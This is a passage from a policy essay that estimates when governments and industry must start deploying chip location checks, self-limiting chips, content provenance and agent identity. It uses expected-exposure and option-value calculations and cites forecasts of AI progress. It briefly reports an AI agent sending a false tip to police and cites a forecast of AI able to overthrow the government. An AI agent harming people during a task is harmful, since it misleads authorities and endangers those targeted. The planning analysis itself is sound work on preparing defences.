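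A registry or a location check does not depend on any threshold, so it can outlast several changes in the rules. As algorithms improve, the regulator can lower the threshold for reports and licences without changing the chips. A threshold built permanently into the hardware would be much harder to change, and it might be far too high by the time such chips had replaced most of the old ones.

### Years remaining

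Cloud companies have already begun reporting, and data centres above the limit must comply by February 2027. A basic registry could follow within about a year if Commerce decides to keep one. The March version of the act allows a registry but does not require it.

Suppose the goal is for 90% of the computing power in exported AI chips to be able to pass a location check that rules out forbidden countries. In a fast case, the act passes in December 2026, Commerce requires signal checks by the end of 2027, sales keep doubling, and Nvidia updates recent chips. Coverage then reaches 94% by the end of 2029. In a slow case, Commerce accepts inspections at first and requires signal checks only from the end of 2030, older chips get no update, and sales are steady. Reaching 90% then takes another 5.4 years, until the middle of 2036.

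That gives about 3 to 9.5 more years from December 2026. The lower half of the range is more likely, because one company designs most of the chips and has already made its software a condition of sale for some buyers. Counted from the introduction of the Chip Security Act in May 2025, the deployment lead time would be roughly 4.5 to 11 years. If the threat arrived in October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of these chips and so created a market for smugglers, exposure would last about 7 to 13.5 years.

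Chips that limit their own use would take about 6 to 10.5 years from the day a government or Nvidia decides to build them. Neither has made that decision, and Nvidia's and China's objections apply more to these chips than to any other kind of tracking.

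## When adoption must begin if the arrival date is uncertain

If the arrival date is known, the latest safe start is that date minus the deployment lead time. For the AI measures, planners have only a range of possible arrival dates and a range of possible lead times, and subtracting the average lead time from the average arrival date can badly mislead them.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a threat will arrive in 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, with chances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Deploying the protection takes 4, 8 or 14 years, with chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the two are independent. The averages are:

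arrival: 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.9 years

deployment: 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 14 = 8.0 years

A deployment that starts today finishes after the threat arrives in six of the twelve possible combinations, even though, going by the averages, it finishes almost a year before. The first three rows of the table give the exposure in years for each combination.

| | Threat in 2 years (0.2) | 5 years (0.3) | 10 years (0.3) | 20 years (0.2) |
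|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment takes 4 years (0.3) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 years (0.5) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 years (0.2) | 12 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Adds to the chance of being late | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Adds to expected exposure, in years | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 |

If the threat arrives in 5 years, for example, the deployment is late if it takes 8 or 14 years, which has a chance of 0.7. That arrival date has a chance of 0.3, so it adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the overall chance of being late. The average exposure in that column is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.3 years, which adds 0.3 × 3.3 = 0.99 years to the expected exposure. Summing across each of the last two rows gives a 0.47 chance of being late and an expected exposure of 2.43 years.

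Averages don't show the risk of finishing late, because finishing early in one case cannot make up for finishing late in another. If deployment takes 4 years, the protection is ready 16 years early for a threat that arrives in 20 years, but that margin is no help if the threat arrives in 2.

Repeating the calculation for other starting dates gives:

| Start | Chance of being late | Expected exposure |
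|---|---|---|
| Six years ago | 0.10 | 0.42 years |
| Three years ago | 0.26 | 1.08 years |
| Today | 0.47 | 2.43 years |
| In three years | 0.71 | 4.17 years |

When the arrival date is uncertain, the latest safe start depends on how much risk of being late is acceptable. Keeping that risk to 10% required starting six years ago, and eliminating it required starting twelve years ago.

Treating deployment time and the threat's arrival date as independent is a strong assumption, because progress in AI could both bring a threat forward and speed up the work against it. If the shortest deployments always went with the earliest threats, expected exposure would fall to 1.0 year if deployment started today. It would rise to 3.3 years if the longest deployments went with the earliest threats, perhaps because the same engineers were busy with other emergencies.

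### When starting now is worth the cost

Starting a year later adds a year of exposure if the deployment would already be late, and none if it would otherwise finish at least a year early. For a short delay, the expected added exposure is therefore the length of the delay multiplied by the probability of being late. In the example, the first year of delay adds 0.47 years of expected exposure, the second 0.56 and the third 0.71, for a total of 1.74.

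Let *p* be the chance that a deployment started now will be late, *H* the harm done by one year of exposure, and *C* the amount saved by starting a year later. Starting now is better than waiting a year if:

*p* × *H* > *C*

Starting now is worthwhile if the harm avoided exceeds *C*, the cost of starting early. *C* is usually much less than the cost of the whole project, most of which people would have to pay later anyway. It covers the interest on money spent sooner, the chance that the project will prove unnecessary, and the value of what people would have learned by waiting. If a year of exposure costs $10 billion, starting today is worthwhile as long as a year's delay would save less than $4.7 billion.

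Once the threat has arrived, any unfinished deployment is already late, so *p* is 1 and each further year of delay adds a full year of exposure. The arrival date no longer affects the decision, which then depends on how much harm the threat does.

### Forecasts of more capable AI

Forecasts of general AI progress differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) polled AI experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. It asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

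In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects far faster progress. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose forecast appears in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave their forecasts in an interview, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

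| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the institute's panel | AI outperforms professionals in all non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100. If it happens by then: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | The same | 80% before 2100. If it happens by then: 50% by 2047 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Erdil | Runaway AI progress that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | 10–20% |
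| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |

The events differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. The panel's dates also leave out the 20% chance that the event does not happen this century. With that chance included, the median expert puts the probability of the event at roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

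Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest, because in both a model can try many ideas and check which ones work. Erdil doubts that better AI with a fixed supply of chips could keep speeding up its own improvement long enough to cause runaway progress.

Recent results count somewhat against the slower forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in the autumn of 2026. In the 2026 poll, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the poll closed, a model reached 3.1 hours. But a computer can check the answers in both mathematics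 and software, so these results are weaker evidence about the other occupations in the panel's definition.

Even the right expert's forecast would be uncertain. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Experts also revise their forecasts in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Anyone who based the start of adoption on their latest forecast would have postponed it in 2025 and then had to hurry in 2026.

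### Why each measure needs its own arrival date

A threat can arrive long before AI outperforms every professional. Convincing fakes were already fooling many people in March 2023. Content provenance takes roughly ten to sixteen years to deploy, so the latest safe start was between 2007 and 2013. The six organisations that founded C2PA in 2021 were at least eight years late. Planners who took the panel's median of 2050 as the arrival date would have put the latest safe start between 2034 and 2040.

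Agents don't need to be very capable to cause trouble. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, was far from the most capable model available in July 2026. Chip smuggling depends on export rules and prices, so the American restrictions of October 2022 mostly determined when that threat arrived.

General forecasts matter more for chips that limit their own use. Governments would want these chips mainly to enforce limits on training the most capable models, so the deadline is when those limits become necessary. That could be 2030 if Patel is right, or decades later if the median expert is right.

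The arrival date is also only the start of the harm. One false tip marked as spam did little damage, but agents that make payments could do much more. After a threat arrives, forecasts of AI progress can still help planners estimate how fast *H* will grow.

### The case for waiting

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution it would cause (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

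The dilemma applies to protections as well as to the technologies they guard against. A signing format or a chip function chosen in 2027 may turn out to address the wrong problem, and by then millions of devices may depend on it. If millions of domain owners had installed the 1997 version of DNSSEC, they would have had to replace it after the 2005 rewrite. Relying on SIKE alone would also have been worse than waiting.

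Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its *option value*. Suppose a project that cannot be undone will turn out to be worth either $10 million or minus $6 million, with equal chances. On average it is worth $2 million, so it seems worth doing. But someone who can find out first, at no cost, will go ahead only in the good case, which is worth $5 million on average:

deciding now: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = $2 million

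finding out first: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = $5 million

option value: 5 − 2 = $3 million

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea for environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for business investment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, and that waiting has this value only if people learn something by waiting.

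*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which even a worthwhile policy should wait. Ending a source of pollution costs $2 billion and brings expected benefits of $2.5 billion. The pollution now does $20 of harm per ton each year. In ten years people will learn whether the annual harm per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on, with equal chances, and the policy is worth its cost only at $30. Changing a single assumption can reverse the conclusion that the policy should wait.

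| Assumption | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Wait ten years | $87 million |
| Pollution clears half as fast | Act now | $162 million |
| 90% of the cost is recoverable if the policy proves unnecessary | Act now | $98 million |
| The future harm is $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | Wait ten years | $506 million |

In the original example, waiting is better because there is an even chance of never spending the $2 billion. The case for acting now is stronger if the damage would last or the costs can be recovered, and weaker if the harm is more uncertain.

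A long lead time weakens this case for waiting. Pindyck's policy begins to cut pollution as soon as people adopt it, but a protection that takes eight years to deploy leaves people exposed for up to eight years after the bad news arrives. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* supports this point for business investment. It finds that uncertainty discourages investment in projects that are quick to build, but when the delay is long enough, more uncertainty can encourage investment over some range of uncertainty. The model describes profit-seeking firms, so the finding may not apply to safety measures.

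People also learn many of the important lessons about a protection only by trying it, as Google and Cloudflare did with post-quantum key establishment.

### Leaving the work to better AI

Deployment may also finish later if people delay it in the hope that more capable AI will soon do the work faster and more cheaply. In the earlier example of a ten-year deployment, AI that made the software stage four times as fast saved only a year and a half. Anyone who waited longer than that for such AI would finish later than someone who started immediately without it.

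The argument for waiting is stronger if AI speeds up every stage. Suppose deployment takes ten years at today's pace, but in three years AI makes all the remaining work ten times as fast. Someone who waits until then can do all the work in one year and finish four years from now. Starting now would leave seven years of work at that point, which would take 0.7 years, so deployment would finish after 3.7 years. Starting early saves less than four months, which may not be worth three years of spending.

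The value of an early start depends on whether AI can shorten the slow stages. So far, AI has shortened standards, certification, purchasing and hardware replacement the least. Starting those stages early therefore keeps most of its value, while it makes sense to leave some of the programming for later.

### Beginning with slow, reversible steps

Planners can begin with the steps that take a long time but cost little to undo, and put off those that are expensive or permanent. This *staged commitment* keeps much of the option value of waiting without losing the years those first steps take. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* makes a related point about large construction projects, where investors can adjust their spending as new information arrives, so a calculation that assumes a fixed plan can mislead them.

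Suppose the deployment in the first example costs $20 billion, including $2 billion for the first three years, which are spent agreeing on a standard and running trials. If planners do that work now and then continue, they avoid the 1.74 years of extra exposure that a three-year wait would cause, which is worth $17.4 billion at $10 billion a year. If they learn after three years that the threat was a false alarm, they have lost $2 billion instead of $20 billion. Even if the chance of a real threat were only one in five, the expected benefit would be about $3.5 billion, still more than the cost of the early work.

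Collingridge similarly recommended that people who cannot predict a decision's consequences choose an option whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without predicting how bad the mistakes will be. The objection is sound, but flexibility is sometimes inexpensive, as with hybrid key establishment.

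A bigger difficulty is that early steps become harder to reverse as people come to depend on them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it. This has begun to happen with agent identity, where some agents still use an old format for the location of their keys. An early standard therefore needs a version number, a way for both sides to agree on a newer version, and an end date for supporting the old one.

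Early trials save time only if they cover steps that the full deployment will need. A pilot in one friendly company may be cheap and reversible, but it won't speed up the full deployment if the slow step is replacing phones.

### Using the gap before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner proposes a different way to time defences. When a leading developer's model first gains a dangerous ability, few people can use it. The cost of reproducing the ability then falls until almost anyone can use it. Toner calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*, because people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls for reducing the harm that a given spread of AI abilities causes, and preparing during the buffer is a way to do this.

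Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of the most capable models, and researchers can test for dangerous abilities earlier. Toner thinks permanent restrictions would fail, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

That is too short for any of the three AI measures if work begins only when the buffer opens. Suppose planners wait until two years before the threat arrives, with the lead times from the first example. Whatever the arrival date, their expected exposure is:

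0.3 × (4 − 2) + 0.5 × (8 − 2) + 0.2 × (14 − 2) = 6.0 years

Starting adoption today gives an expected exposure of 2.43 years. The buffer may be shorter than two years. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, puts the gap between the most advanced AI and what the public can use at a few months at most. With a three-month buffer, expected exposure would be 7.75 years.

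A buffer is much more useful if the slow work is already done. A browser maker that has built and tested a protection can switch it on within months, and a government that already has a chip registry can quickly extend it to another kind of chip. Toner's examples, such as stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect disease, also work best if people start them before the buffer begins. Toner accepts that a buffer might be too short to prevent great damage.

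### Whether slow adoption also delays the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when developers create it. Companies and governments take years to change how they work, so society has time to respond even if models improve quickly. If harms spread as slowly as benefits, planners could start later than forecasts of AI capability suggest.

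This is reasonable for harms that depend on organisations adopting AI. A hospital cannot become over-reliant on an AI system before it has bought one and changed its procedures. According to the paper, many people had also wrongly expected AI to be manipulating elections already, which is a useful warning against assuming that a threat has arrived whenever AI gains a new ability.

But the argument does not apply to attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A forger needs only a program and a social network account, while defenders need purchasing departments and staff training. Slow adoption can therefore delay the protection without delaying the attack, as happened with fake pictures.

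Of the three AI measures, agent identity fits the argument best. Much of the trouble that agents cause, such as unwanted traffic and mistaken form submissions, will grow with the number of people who use them, so slow adoption of agents would give websites more time. However, a few large companies can give agents to millions of users with one update, and criminals can run their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience rather than wait. Resilience means the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Because they think AI's effects are hard to predict, they favour defences that work in many possible futures. This supports early work on tools with several uses, such as a way to trace an agent's operator, more than early work on a chip built to enforce one limit.

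### Start dates for the three measures

The table applies the rule to the AI measures, with compute tracking split in two. Each latest safe start is the arrival date minus the estimated lead time. The last two columns are judgements, because nobody has measured the harm of a year's exposure or the cost of starting a year early for any of these measures.

| Measure | Arrival date | Latest safe start | Judgement: begin now | Judgement: hold back |
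|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | March 2023 | 2007–2013 | Signing by default on new phones, without names. Social networks that keep and show the records | Treating unsigned pictures as suspect |
| Agent identity | July 2026 | 2014–2021 | Signatures from all large operators, with private records of who gave each instruction | Blocking unsigned agents on ordinary websites |
| Location checks for AI chips | October 2022 | 2011–2018 | A registry, and trials of signal checks alongside inspections | Requiring one method everywhere before the trials finish |
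| Chips that limit their own use | Unknown: 2030 and 2040 as examples | 2019–2024 for 2030, 2029–2034 for 2040 | Design work, and attempts by outside experts to break the designs | Building the limits into chips for sale |

For the first three rows, the threat has arrived and the latest safe start has passed. Starting now can still be worthwhile, because *p* is now 1 and finishing a year earlier removes a year of exposure. The decision depends only on whether a year of harm exceeds the savings from a year's delay.

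Agent identity probably passes most easily. Operators can add signatures through software updates and change them later, so *C* is low. The harm is also likely to grow as agents handle more money. The result would change if signing made it easy to trace what individuals do online, so in the table, users' names stay in the operators' private records.

The harm is harder to judge for provenance. Fake pictures are common, but researchers have not shown how much damage signed photographs would prevent. The main reason to start now is that people replace their phones slowly. A phone sold without signing in 2027 may still be taking unsigned pictures in 2033, unless its maker can add signing through a software update. Signing by default costs little per phone, and the manufacturer can turn it off if it causes problems.

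A chip registry is also cheap and reversible, and a government needs one to interpret any location check. The checks are less certain to be worth their cost, because they don't detect a forbidden customer renting chips in a permitted country. Trials can measure how often compliant chips fail the check before a law penalizes failure.

The arrival date still matters much for only one row of the table, chips that limit their own use. These would take about 6 to 10.5 years from a decision to build them. If that decision came at the end of 2026, the chips would be ready between the end of 2032 and the middle of 2037, too late for an arrival in 2030 but in time for one in 2040. If they took the full 10.5 years, a decision after the middle of 2029 would be too late for 2040 as well.

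Deciding on the requirements, designing the chip and testing its security take 2.5 to 4.5 of those years. If that work began now, it would end between mid-2029 and mid-2031, and a government could then decide whether to require the chips. By then it would know whether AI had advanced as fast as Patel expects, whether the designs had survived attack, and whether the United States and China had any agreement that the chips could be used to enforce.
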